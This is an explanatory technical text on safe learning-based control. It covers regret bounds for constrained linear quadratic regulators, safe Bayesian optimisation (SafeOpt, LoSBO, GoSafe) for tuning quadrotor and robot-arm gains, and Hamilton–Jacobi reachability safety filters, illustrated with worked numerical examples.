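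If a learner knows only that the coefficient 1.2 lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and the coefficient 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, it can guarantee to keep the link within the limit only from starting angles up to 1 degree. Halving the width of both ranges raises this to 1.4 degrees, and knowing both coefficients exactly raises it to 2 degrees.

Control theorists study this situation as the constrained linear quadratic regulator. The state x and the input u are lists of numbers, and the system follows

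x_next = Ax + Bu + w

where w is random noise and the learner does not know the matrices A and B. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs, and linear limits on the state and the input apply at every step. The learner gets a single run with no resets. Its regret is its total cost minus what the best safe linear controller, designed with full knowledge of A and B, would pay on average over the same number of steps. Each controller pays for the states it brings about, so this regret includes the delayed effects that the static problem leaves out. The comparison uses linear controllers because nobody has an efficient way to compute the best policy of any kind under such limits, even when A and B are known.

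### Exploring with bounded noise

To learn A and B, the controller has to vary its inputs, but random inputs can push the state over a limit. In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) therefore add random inputs of bounded size to a controller designed to keep the state within its limits despite them.

Designing that controller by solving for a gain matrix K is awkward. The closed loop multiplies the effect of a past disturbance by the same matrix at every step, so the state depends on powers of K, and the limits are not convex in K. System-level synthesis avoids this by directly choosing the responses, which are how much a disturbance from t steps ago should affect the current state and input. Linear equations involving A and B relate these responses, and any responses that satisfy the equations correspond to a controller.

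For the joint with a gain of 1.4, a knock of 0.1 degrees leaves an error of 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025. If every knock pushes the same way, the errors add up to at most 0.2 degrees. A limit on the angle becomes a convex limit on the summed sizes of the responses. Exploratory torques of up to 0.4 newton-metres act like further knocks of up to 0.2 degrees and raise the worst-case angle to 0.6 degrees. Larger exploratory inputs make the estimates of A and B more accurate but need more room inside the limits.

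Dean and colleagues simulated a system with two state variables, position and speed, whose input changes the speed. Both variables had to stay between −8 and 8, and the input between −4 and 4. Disturbances were at most 0.1, exploratory inputs were at most 0.5, and the initial model error was 0.1. The plotted runs stayed within the limits, and across 400 trials the estimation error fell with time. With a model error of 0.001 and no exploration, the controller could start from states closer to the limits.

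Their theorem bounds the cost of the controller designed after learning, relative to that of the best controller, but does not bound regret during learning. The bound requires a comparison controller that respects tighter limits. In the simulated example, no such controller existed for model errors of 0.05 or more, while for errors of 0.03 or less it was nearly optimal. The theorem therefore gave no bound on the cost at the initial error of 0.1, although the method could already guarantee safety.

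### Changing policy in the middle of a run

A learner can benefit from its data during the run only by changing its policy, but switching between two safe policies can break a limit. Suppose the joint's torque must stay below 0.4 newton-metres. With a gain of 0.9, knocks can build up an error of 0.4 degrees, which produces a torque of 0.36. With a gain of 2.4, the error never exceeds 0.1 degrees and the torque never exceeds 0.24. Both gains are safe on their own, but if the controller switches from 0.9 to 2.4 when the error is 0.4 degrees, the required torque is 0.96. This breaks the limit because the error is larger than any that would arise under the higher gain alone. The loop still remains stable throughout, since switching cannot destabilise a single joint.

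If the gain instead rises by 0.05 at each step, the change takes 30 steps and the torque stays below 0.4, because the error shrinks while the gain grows. Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, built a learning algorithm on such slow changes. Its policies compute the input from the last H knocks:

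u_t = M₁w_{t−1} + M₂w_{t−2} + … + M_H w_{t−H}

The learner cannot measure a disturbance, so it estimates each one by subtracting the state its model predicted from the measured state. The matrices M₁ to M_H define the policy. With this kind of policy, the limits on states and inputs become linear limits on the matrices' entries, so the safe policies form a polytope for any number of state variables. The learner tightens the limits to allow for errors in the model, its own exploratory noise, disturbances more than H steps old, and gradual changes in the policy.

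The estimated polytope changes when new data arrive. A straight path from the old policy to the new one may pass outside both the old and new polytopes, so the algorithm first moves to a policy in their overlap and then to the new policy. Each segment of this path stays inside one of the polytopes because both are convex.

The run consists of episodes, each twice as long as the last. In an episode of N steps, the learner explores for about N^(2/3) steps, updates its model, and acts without exploratory noise for the rest. Li and colleagues proved regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps. In their analysis, exploring throughout would give regret of order T^(3/4). For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 31,600 instead of 10,000. The input limits always hold, and the state limits hold for the whole run with probability at least 1 − p, where p is a small number that the designer chooses.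 The guarantee applies only when the system starts near the target, so it covers a drone holding its position in the wind but not its flight to that position.

### Noise without a bound

Both of these methods need a known bound on the knocks, but engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which has no bound. If the joint's knocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, even a controller that cancels all earlier errors leaves the link more than 0.4 degrees from the vertical about once in 16,000 steps. A larger limit makes violations rarer, but no torque can rule one out at the next step, so a worst-case safe decision set is empty in every state.

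*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting the expected next state, ax + bu, in a system with one state variable and one input. For bounded noise, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the state with a suitable margin. For normally distributed noise, this constraint is much weaker, because a link whose expected angle is exactly at the limit ends up beyond it half the time. The designer would have to set the limit on the expected state well inside the real limit.

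The benchmark for the learner is the class of truncated linear controllers, which apply u = −Kx where that is safe and otherwise apply the torque that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit, much as a safety filter would. If the joint's expected angle may not exceed 0.3 degrees, a gain of 1.4 is safe when the joint is at 0.5 degrees. At 1 degree, the same gain would apply −1.4 newton-metres and leave the expected angle at 0.5 degrees, so the controller applies −1.8 newton-metres instead. This benchmark is stronger than the best safe linear controller because, with unbounded noise, the only linear controller that always respects the limit is the one that cancels the whole state at every step.

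Schiffer and Janson proved regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner explores for about √T steps, which leaves a model error of order T^(−1/4), or about 0.03 for a million steps if constants are ignored. Then one of two arguments applies, depending on how far the noise can push the state:

- If the noise is small compared with the limits, the best unconstrained controller rarely needs correcting. In a run of a million steps, corrections affect about 3 per cent of the steps and add about 0.03 to the cost each time, so they add about 1,000 in total, which is √T.
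- If the noise is large, the limits alter the torque in a constant fraction of the steps, and these alterations help the learner. Under a fixed gain of 1.4, the data reveal only that a − 1.4b is 0.5, which fits a = 1.2 and b = 0.5 but also a = 1.34 and b = 0.6. A torque that departs from the fixed rule separates the two models.

In a companion paper, Schiffer and Janson (2024) call the second effect "free exploration". That paper had reached a rate of √T only for sufficiently widespread noise, and T^(2/3) otherwise. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because with very loose limits the problem becomes the unconstrained one, where √T is the best possible rate.

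The argument does not directly extend to robots with more state variables. In the one-dimensional system, a single input can always bring the expected state back inside the limits. If a joint with inertia drifts too far, it may need several steps to return, and Schiffer and Janson point out that it is then unclear how to define safety under unbounded noise.

### √T in many dimensions

Hutchinson and colleagues' 2026 paper on safe control defines safety by a chance constraint, which requires each limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. If the noise is normally distributed and the controller is linear, the state is normally distributed too, so the constraint becomes a limit on the state's variance. For a limit of 0.4 degrees and a δ of 1 per cent, the joint's angle may have a standard deviation of at most 0.4/2.33, or 0.172 degrees. With knocks of standard deviation 0.1,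 gains between about 0.77 and 4.03 meet this condition.

The algorithm plans with a covariance matrix Σ, which records the variances of all states and inputs and how they vary together. For the joint, Σ contains the variance of the angle, the variance of the torque and their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the angle's variance gives the gain, and any torque variance that the gain doesn't account for becomes random exploration. The average of two achievable steady-state covariances always corresponds to a stable policy, so the algorithm can mix an ambitious plan with a safe one. Averaging two stabilising gain matrices doesn't guarantee stability.

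After a first period of about √T steps with random inputs, it proceeds as follows.

1. **Estimate the dynamics from delayed data.** The learner fits A and B by least squares but leaves out the most recent measurements, a number that grows only like log T. If the latest knocks influenced both the state and the choice of gain, the state would no longer be normal, and the variance would no longer determine the probability of a violation. The delay keeps the recent gains independent of the recent knocks.

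2. **Choose an optimistic covariance.** Among the covariances that respect the limits and could be the steady state of some plausible system, the learner finds the one with the lowest cost. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

3. **Scale it back.** As in the static problem, the optimistic choice may be unsafe for the true system. The learner mixes it with the estimated covariance of the known safe policy, and uses as much of the optimistic one as the pessimistic set allows. Suppose the joint's variance must be at most 0.0296. The optimistic plan has a variance of 0.029 and needs a margin of 0.005 for uncertainty, while the safe policy has 0.0133 and needs 0.002. The mixture can then contain about 76 per cent of the optimistic plan.

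4. **Change the policy slowly.** At each step, the target covariance moves a fraction of order 1/√T of the way towards the new mixture. With a fraction of 0.001, it covers half the distance in about 700 steps.

The learner repeats the first three steps only when its information has doubled, judged by the same determinant rule as in OSOCO. It repeats the fourth at every time step.

The target covariance must change slowly because the limit on Σ applies to the steady state, and the state's actual covariance lags behind the target. Suppose the joint's torque may exceed 0.6 newton-metres with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Gains of 0.9 and 2.4 both satisfy this in steady state. A sudden switch from 0.9 to 2.4 applies the high gain to the wide spread of angles left by the low one, which raises the probability to about 5 per cent. When the target moves slowly, the actual covariance stays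 close to it, and a small margin covers the difference. Each move to a new mixture adds regret of order √T, but the number of moves grows only like log T, so the total regret stays of order √T apart from logarithmic factors.

| Result | Noise | Limit on the state | Guarantee on cost | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | bounded | worst case | cost after learning | any number |
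| Li and colleagues | bounded | worst case | regret T^(2/3) | any number |
| Schiffer and Janson | thin tails, such as normal | expected next state | regret √T | one |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | normal | chance constraint at each step | regret √T | any number |

The better rate in the last row was proved under a weaker kind of limit, so it does not settle whether √T is possible in many dimensions under worst-case limits. The bound also holds only for sufficiently long runs, and Hutchinson and colleagues give both the minimum length and the constant in front of √T as unspecified polynomials. If a √T bound has ten times the constant of a T^(2/3) bound, it becomes smaller only after a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps per second. The main texts of the three papers with regret bounds contain proofs but no simulations, so they provide no measured regret to indicate how large the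 constants are in practice.

### What one per cent per step allows

A chance constraint of 1 per cent per step permits an average of ten violations in 1,000 steps. The joint takes 100 seconds to make that many steps, so the link may be over the limit for one step every ten seconds on average. Each limit has its own allowance, so a link with a limit on each side can have an expected 20 violations. Violations tend to cluster, because a link that drifts over the limit often stays there for several steps, but this does not change the expected number.

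This may be acceptable if crossing the limit only makes a motor run hot for a moment. If crossing it means a fall, the designer needs a much smaller δ. Setting δ to 0.001 per cent per step is enough to keep the chance of any violation in 1,000 steps below 1 per cent. With a limit of 0.4 degrees, the standard deviation of the angle could then be at most 0.094 degrees. The latest knock alone contributes 0.1 degrees, so no linear controller can meet this constraint. The designer would have to accept a wider limit or reduce the knocks.

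The input limits are also chance constraints, because a linear controller responds to a rare large disturbance with a large torque. If that torque exceeded a real motor's maximum, the motor would deliver only the maximum, and the linear model used in the proof would not describe the robot during those steps.

### The first controller is an assumption

All these methods need a safe starting point. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that with zero input the system is stable and meets every limit with a margin. The upright joint falls over with its motor off, so an engineer must first supply a stabilising gain, such as 1.4, and let the algorithm add torques to those the gain produces. Li and colleagues assume a known set of possible models and one controller that stabilises all of them. Schiffer and Janson assume an initial controller that keeps the expected state inside the limits with a margin.

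Dean and colleagues come closest to computing the first controller. Their method designs it from a rough model with known error bounds, and a solution to the design problem proves that the controller is safe. The method cannot start if there is no solution, as happens when the joint's motor strength is so uncertain that no single gain stabilises every model within the error bounds.

The learner needs some prior knowledge of a and b. Without it, any first torque could violate the limit for some possible joint, and the learner has no data yet to rule that joint out. These algorithms are therefore proven to improve an already stable robot without violating its limits, but the engineer must still find the first stable controller.

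## Tuning a quadrotor's controller without a crash

The Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. Its on-board software turns a requested pitch angle into rotor speeds by rules that its users do not know, so an engineer has no accurate model of the closed loop. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a position controller around this software without a model. To move the drone in one horizontal direction, the controller requests a pitch angle

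u = k₁·(x − r) + k₂·v

where x is the drone's position, r its target and v its speed. Separate controllers handle the other two directions and the heading.

Each action is a pair of gains (k₁, k₂) that the drone keeps for a whole test flight, so every flight must be safe. Holding the gains constant avoids the instability that rapid switching can cause, but the engineer must still predict from earlier flights whether a new pair will keep the drone stable.

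### A performance floor in place of a stability test

In each test the drone had five seconds to move one metre. Its score was the negative of a weighted sum of squared position errors, speeds, angles and commands, so higher scores were better. Berkenkamp and colleagues call a pair of gains safe if its score, leaving out measurement noise, is at least a fixed floor. They based the floor on 95 per cent of the initial controller's score. It has to lie slightly below the initial score, because otherwise the algorithm could not classify any neighbouring gains as safe. (Scores are negative, so the printed formula puts the floor slightly above the initial score and makes the initial gains unsafe. This looks like a sign error.)

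They use a floor because an unstable controller usually scores much worse than a stable one if the test is long enough. The motor joint that holds a link upright shows why the length matters. Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared angles and squared torques, and the initial gain is 4.3, which is stable but overcorrects. Starting from 1 degree, this gain has a penalty of 199 over five seconds. A gain of 0.39 is unstable, since the angle grows by half a per cent per step, but its penalty is only 74 because the motor applies so little torque. A floor near the initial gain's score would therefore admit it. In an 11-second test, the unstable gain's penalty is about 229, and the floor would exclude it.

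The floor is therefore a reasonable stand-in for stability only if the test is long enough for a slow instability to show and the initial controller is not too poor. It also covers only the manoeuvre tested, so gains that handle a one-metre step well may still fail in a strong gust. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several separate limits, so an engineer can also restrict quantities such as the drone's angle or the size of its commands.

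### Predicting the score of untested gains

The method needs to predict the score of gains that nobody has flown, with an error bar on each prediction. It models the score directly with a Gaussian process, the type of model that the pendulum learner used for its dynamics.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(a, a′), gives the covariance between the scores of two pairs of gains, a and a′. After some flights with scores y, the prediction for an untested pair a has

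mean μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(a)

The matrix K holds the covariances between the pairs already flown, the vector k(a) holds the covariances between a and those pairs, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance depends on which pairs were flown but not on their scores.

The kernel describes how quickly the score can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel, a common type for moderately smooth functions, with a length scale of 0.05. The scores of two pairs that differ by 0.05 in one gain have a correlation of 0.48, which falls to 0.14 at a difference of 0.1. A longer length scale makes the algorithm faster and less cautious, but it can make the error bars too narrow.

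### Which gains SafeOpt tries

The algorithm is a modified version of SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Both use Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that choose the next experiment with a probabilistic model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first applied such methods to robot hardware in 2007, and that the quadrotor study brought safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics.

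SafeOpt works with a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ on the score, where β sets the width of the error bars. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2. Starting from gains known to be safe, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Admit every pair of gains whose lower bound is at least the floor. These pairs form the estimated safe decision set.
2. Within this set, mark the pairs that might be the best, meaning that their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
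3. Also mark the pairs that might enlarge the set. A pair qualifies if a score at its upper bound would lift the lower bound of some excluded pair above the floor.
4. Fly the marked pair with the widest error bar, then update the Gaussian process.

Suppose the floor is 0.35 and the model predicts a score of 0.50 for a pair of gains, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lower bound is 0.50 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.30, so SafeOpt excludes the pair even though its predicted score is above the floor. If a flight with similar gains halves the deviation and leaves the mean unchanged, the lower bound rises to 0.40 and SafeOpt can try the pair. If the flight goes badly, so that the deviation halves but the mean drops to 0.42, the lower bound is 0.32 and the pair stays excluded.

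| Pair of gains | Mean | Deviation | Lower to upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.70 | safe, may be the best |
| B, before a nearby flight | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 | excluded |
| B, after a nearby flight | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 | safe, may be the best |
| C | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.36 to 0.48 | safe, cannot be the best |

SafeOpt would fly C only if the result might enlarge the set. With the quadrotor's kernel, a flight has much effect only on nearby pairs. Even without measurement noise, one flight halves the deviation only for pairs within about 0.018 of it, if there are no other data nearby.

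The original SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the score can change per unit change in a controller gain. Berkenkamp and colleagues left it out because it would be one more number to tune, and relied on the Gaussian process alone. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a later variant that separates enlarging the safe set from optimising within it.

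### Thirty flights

The search covered 10,000 pairs of gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included positive gains, which certainly cause a crash. The initial pair, (−0.4, −0.4), was stable but performed poorly, and lowering the gains further made the drone unstable.

SafeOpt first tried pairs of gains close to the initial pair to locate the safe region. It then tested more widely spaced pairs to enlarge the region, and finally searched the most promising part in finer steps. None of the gains it tried in 30 flights scored below the floor. The final controller reached the target quickly and smoothly, while the initial one responded poorly. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot the drone's position to show this improvement but give no percentage.

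An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with the pair (0.1, 0.1), where the model was least certain, and those gains are unstable. The restriction to safe gains therefore mattered from the first flight. But 30 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the flights had been independent, all 30 would still have succeeded about one time in twenty with a failure probability of nearly 10 per cent per flight.

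### How wide should the error bars be?

In theory, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gain SafeOpt tries is safe. This guarantee requires error bars that contain the true score for all gains and after all trials at once, which a width of two standard deviations does not ensure. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretical β with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

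Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of one variable, which stood in for a robot's unknown score. On the worst function, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The average over all 100 functions was about 4 per cent of runs. They acknowledge that guessed values have worked in practice. However, an engineer can't tell in advance whether the robot's score resembles the worst function, and finding a good β by trial and error would require the failures that the method is supposed to prevent.

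Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from a bound that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ))

R is an upper bound on the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed by the Gaussian process, and K is the matrix of covariances between the inputs tried so far. B is an upper bound on the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, a kernel-dependent measure of how large and uneven the function is.

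In the main experiments, B was 10, R and λ were both 0.01, and δ was 1 per cent. With these values, the formula gives a β of 10.3 before the first trial and at most about 11 after 20 trials, so nearly all of the width comes from B. At β = 10.3, the pair with a mean of 0.50 would need a deviation below 0.015 for its lower bound to exceed the floor of 0.35.

Fiedler and colleagues ran each version 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions, all of which had a true norm of 10. The table gives final performance as the recommended input's score above the floor, divided by the gap between the floor and the best possible score.

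| Method | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

A correct B removed the violations, but almost a third of the runs could not start. Doubling B for extra safety kept more than two thirds from starting. An engineer therefore needs a fairly accurate value, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. A correct B is not enough for safety if the kernel is wrong. When they made the kernel's length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt also tried unsafe inputs.

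### Safety from a limit on the slope

Their second remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps the Gaussian process but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L for the score and a bound E on the measurement noise. After a trial with gains a and a measured score y, LoSBO admits every pair a′ for which

y − E − L·(distance from a to a′) ≥ floor

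Suppose a flight with gain pair a scores y = 0.50, the noise is at most E = 0.02, and the true score changes by at most L = 5 per unit of gain. The true score at a is then at least y − E = 0.48, and moving to another pair a′ can lower it by at most L times the distance. With a floor of 0.35, every pair within (0.50 − 0.02 − 0.35)/5 = 0.026 of a is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty for any β, so the engineer can tune β for fast learning without risking safety.

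LoSBO had the best results in the table, but Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10 per cent. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works with a good value of L, which an engineer would still have to find. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. An engineer cannot estimate L from trials on the robot, because those trials would already have to be safe.

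A single value of L is restrictive because performance changes much faster near the edge of the stable range. For the upright joint, the total cost is flat at the best gain of 1.17, but at a gain of 0.5 it changes by about 115 per unit of gain. If the limit is the cost at 0.5, all gains from 0.5 to about 3.15 are safe, but a trial at the best gain proves safety only within 0.08 of that gain, so the learner has to move outwards in small steps. LoSBO also lacks a proof, which SafeOpt has, that it will eventually explore everything it can safely reach.

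Both algorithms search a grid, which limits the number of gains they can tune. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose another variant, LoS-GP-UCB, which searches the balls of safe gains around earlier trials without a grid.

### Can data supply the missing bound?

Researchers have since tried to estimate the RKHS norm from measurements, but the data give only a lower limit. The smoothest curve through a finite set of points has a norm no larger than that of the true function, which can always have a sharp dip between the points. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes a common workaround, multiplying this lower limit by a safety factor. According to the same paper, finding a reliable bound that is not too cautious is an open problem.

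*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (AISTATS 2025) estimates the norm from data, gives statistical guarantees for the estimate and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm differently, from how fast the approximation error shrinks as the number of samples grows. It also repeats the warning that commonly used heuristics invalidate all safety guarantees.

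Other work improves the rest of the method without addressing the norm problem. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles many kinds of measurement noise, as long as the engineer can sample it, but assumes a known norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives a new error bound and compares it with older ones on a simulated safe-control problem. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound led to the lowest success rate, and the new bound did best with many data points. Less cautious error bars can therefore recover some of the performance lost by requiring a valid guarantee.

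*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) follows the Lipschitz approach. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements to reduce computation. The paper compares CoLSafe with SafeOpt in simulation and on a real seven-joint Franka robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

### Safe gains on the other side of a gap

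SafeOpt expands its safe set outwards from the initial gains, so it cannot cross a band of unsafe gains to reach a separate safe region. Such regions exist, for example, when a controller measures only part of the state. Flights on one side of the band give almost no information about the other side. With the quadrotor's kernel, a perfect measurement reduces the standard deviation at gains 0.1 away by only about 1 per cent, and SafeOpt can't collect data inside the band without flying with unsafe gains.

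Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get around this by watching the robot during each trial. SafeOpt chooses a controller and learns the result at the end, but a robot in trouble can often still recover if it changes controllers in time. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. Learn from which other states the known safe gains can also keep the robot safe. These gains become backup controllers for those states.
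3. Try gains from anywhere in the search range, and switch to a backup when the robot reaches the edge of the region where one is known to work.

The robot switches only once, to gains that the algorithm has already found to be safe from that state.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. They tuned two gains. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn the backup region, GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than SafeOpt had found. The pole never fell. A standard optimiser that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with ten failures in one run, and in 18 trials with seven failures in another. Avoiding those failures took more than 100 extra trials, which is worthwhile if a fall would break the robot. GoSafe's implementation used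 a guessed width, β = 3, so its proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

Exploring the backup region requires a grid over the robot's states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by reusing the safe trials. If a flight with certain gains stays safe from start to finish, those gains are a valid backup for every state along its path. How the robot later reaches one of these states does not matter, because its future depends only on its current state and its controller. This reasoning works for limits that apply at each moment, such as the distance to an obstacle, but not for limits on a total, such as energy use, because the robot may already have used most of the energy allowed before it switches to the backup.

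GoSafeOpt made it possible to search for separate safe regions on a real seven-joint Franka arm, where Sukhija and colleagues report considerably better performance than with SafeOpt. Its guarantee still requires a known norm bound, Lipschitz constants, and a limit on how far the state can move between two measurements, which they concede can be hard to estimate. If this limit is set too high, the backup takes over too early, and the algorithm records the trial as failed even when the new gains would have worked.

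## A quadrotor guarded by a safe set computed in advance

SafeOpt has to start from gains that already keep the drone in the air, but in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), a quadrotor started learning in mid-air with every gain at zero, so it first fell. It never crashed, because a second controller took over before the fall became unrecoverable. Before the flight, Fisac and colleagues had used a rough model of the drone to compute this controller and the set of states from which it can prevent a crash. Because this controller handles safety, the learner can be any algorithm.

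### A game against the disturbance

The model covers vertical flight only. The state x consists of the altitude h and the vertical speed v, and the action u is a thrust command between 0 and 1:

rate of change of h = v

rate of change of v = k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x)

Fisac and colleagues found the constants k_T and k_0 by putting the drone on a scale and measuring how much the reading dropped at different thrusts. The disturbance d(x) stands for every force the model leaves out. It is unknown, but they assume it stays within a bound, such as ±1.5 m/s².

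Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. The controller picks the thrust to keep the drone between the floor and the ceiling, and the opponent picks the disturbance, within the bound, to push the drone out of that range. If the controller can win, it can also keep the drone in that range under any real disturbance within the bound.

The score depends on a margin l(x), which is zero or positive exactly when x is in the constraint set. For the drone, l can be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer, with a negative sign outside the room. The outcome of a flight is the smallest margin that ever occurs. The value function V(x) is this outcome when the flight starts at x and both players play as well as possible:

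V(x) = min over disturbances, max over controls, of the smallest l along the flight

(Strictly, the disturbance is a strategy that can react to the current thrust but cannot foresee later ones.)

The controller can keep the drone in the room forever from any state x with V(x) ≥ 0. The opponent can force it out from every other state, so the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set that is safe against every disturbance within the bound.

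### The recursion on a small grid

In discrete time, the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one from the next state onwards. V therefore satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x_next) }

Suppose the drone is h cells above the floor and falls s cells per step, with the ceiling out of reach. After each drop, s changes by u + d. The controller picks u, any whole number from −2 (full thrust) to 1 (motors off), and d is a gust of −1, 0 or 1. The margin l is h. The computer starts with V = l everywhere and applies the recursion to every pair (h, s) until V stops changing. At h = 5, this gives the following values of V.

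| Round | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

Each round looks one step further ahead. After two rounds, a drone falling at 3 cells per step still looks barely safe. The third round shows that it will hit the floor, because the worst gusts halve its braking and it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. For speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the lowest safe heights are 0, 1, 3 and 6 cells. Without gusts, they would be 0, 1, 2 and 4.

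The finished table also gives the safe decision set. At h = 3 and s = 2, where V is zero, the drone will be at height 1 after the next step, so its speed must then be at most 1 even if the gust is unfavourable. Only full thrust achieves this. At h = 5 and s = 2, the controller can choose either −2 or −1.

### The allowed thrusts at the boundary

The continuous-time version of the recursion is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

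min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x,u,d) } = 0

f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V is the list of slopes of V. The computer starts from V = l at some final time T and works backwards. As T grows, V stops changing inside the safe set, and ∂V/∂t becomes zero there. The equation then requires max_u min_d ∇V·f to be at least zero, so in every safe state the controller has some action that keeps V from falling.

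At the boundary, where V is zero, the allowed actions are those that satisfy

min_d ∇V(x)·f(x,u,d) ≥ 0

At the boundary of the safe set, where V = 0, only full thrust is safe, because any other action would let some disturbance push V below zero. Suppose full thrust accelerates the drone upwards at 5 m/s² after subtracting gravity, and the disturbance can reduce this by up to 1.5 m/s². A drone falling at speed w needs w²/7 metres to stop, so near the floor V = h − w²/7, where h is the drone's height above the floor. If a is the upward acceleration from thrust minus gravity and d is the acceleration from the disturbance, V changes at the rate −w + (2w/7)·(a + d). With the worst disturbance, d = −1.5, this rate is non-negative only if a is 5. A drone falling at 2 m/s reaches the boundary 0.57 m above the floor.

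Inside the boundary, every action is allowed for at least a moment, because V cannot jump. This gives the filter rule that Fisac and colleagues use:

- if V(x) > 0, apply the learner's action;
- otherwise, apply the safe policy, which picks the action with the largest min_d ∇V·f.

At the boundary, Fisac and colleagues prefer the action that raises V fastest. Applying the allowed action nearest to the learner's would be enough, but raising V fastest leaves more room for error if the model is wrong. Both V and the safe policy are look-up tables, so the filter needs almost no computation in flight.

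The rule depends on continuous time. On the grid, V is 1 at h = 4 and s = 2, but any action other than full thrust can lead to a crash. A digital controller must therefore step in while V is still slightly positive, or check the next state as well.

### Learning the bound in flight

A wide disturbance bound makes the safe set small, but a narrow one may not contain the real disturbance. Fisac and colleagues therefore learn the bound from flight data. They measure the drone's acceleration and subtract the model's prediction. If the model predicts −1.0 m/s² and the drone accelerates at −1.4 m/s², the disturbance in that state is −0.4 m/s². A Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate a mean and standard deviation at every grid point, and the new bound is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The computer then solves the game again with this bound.

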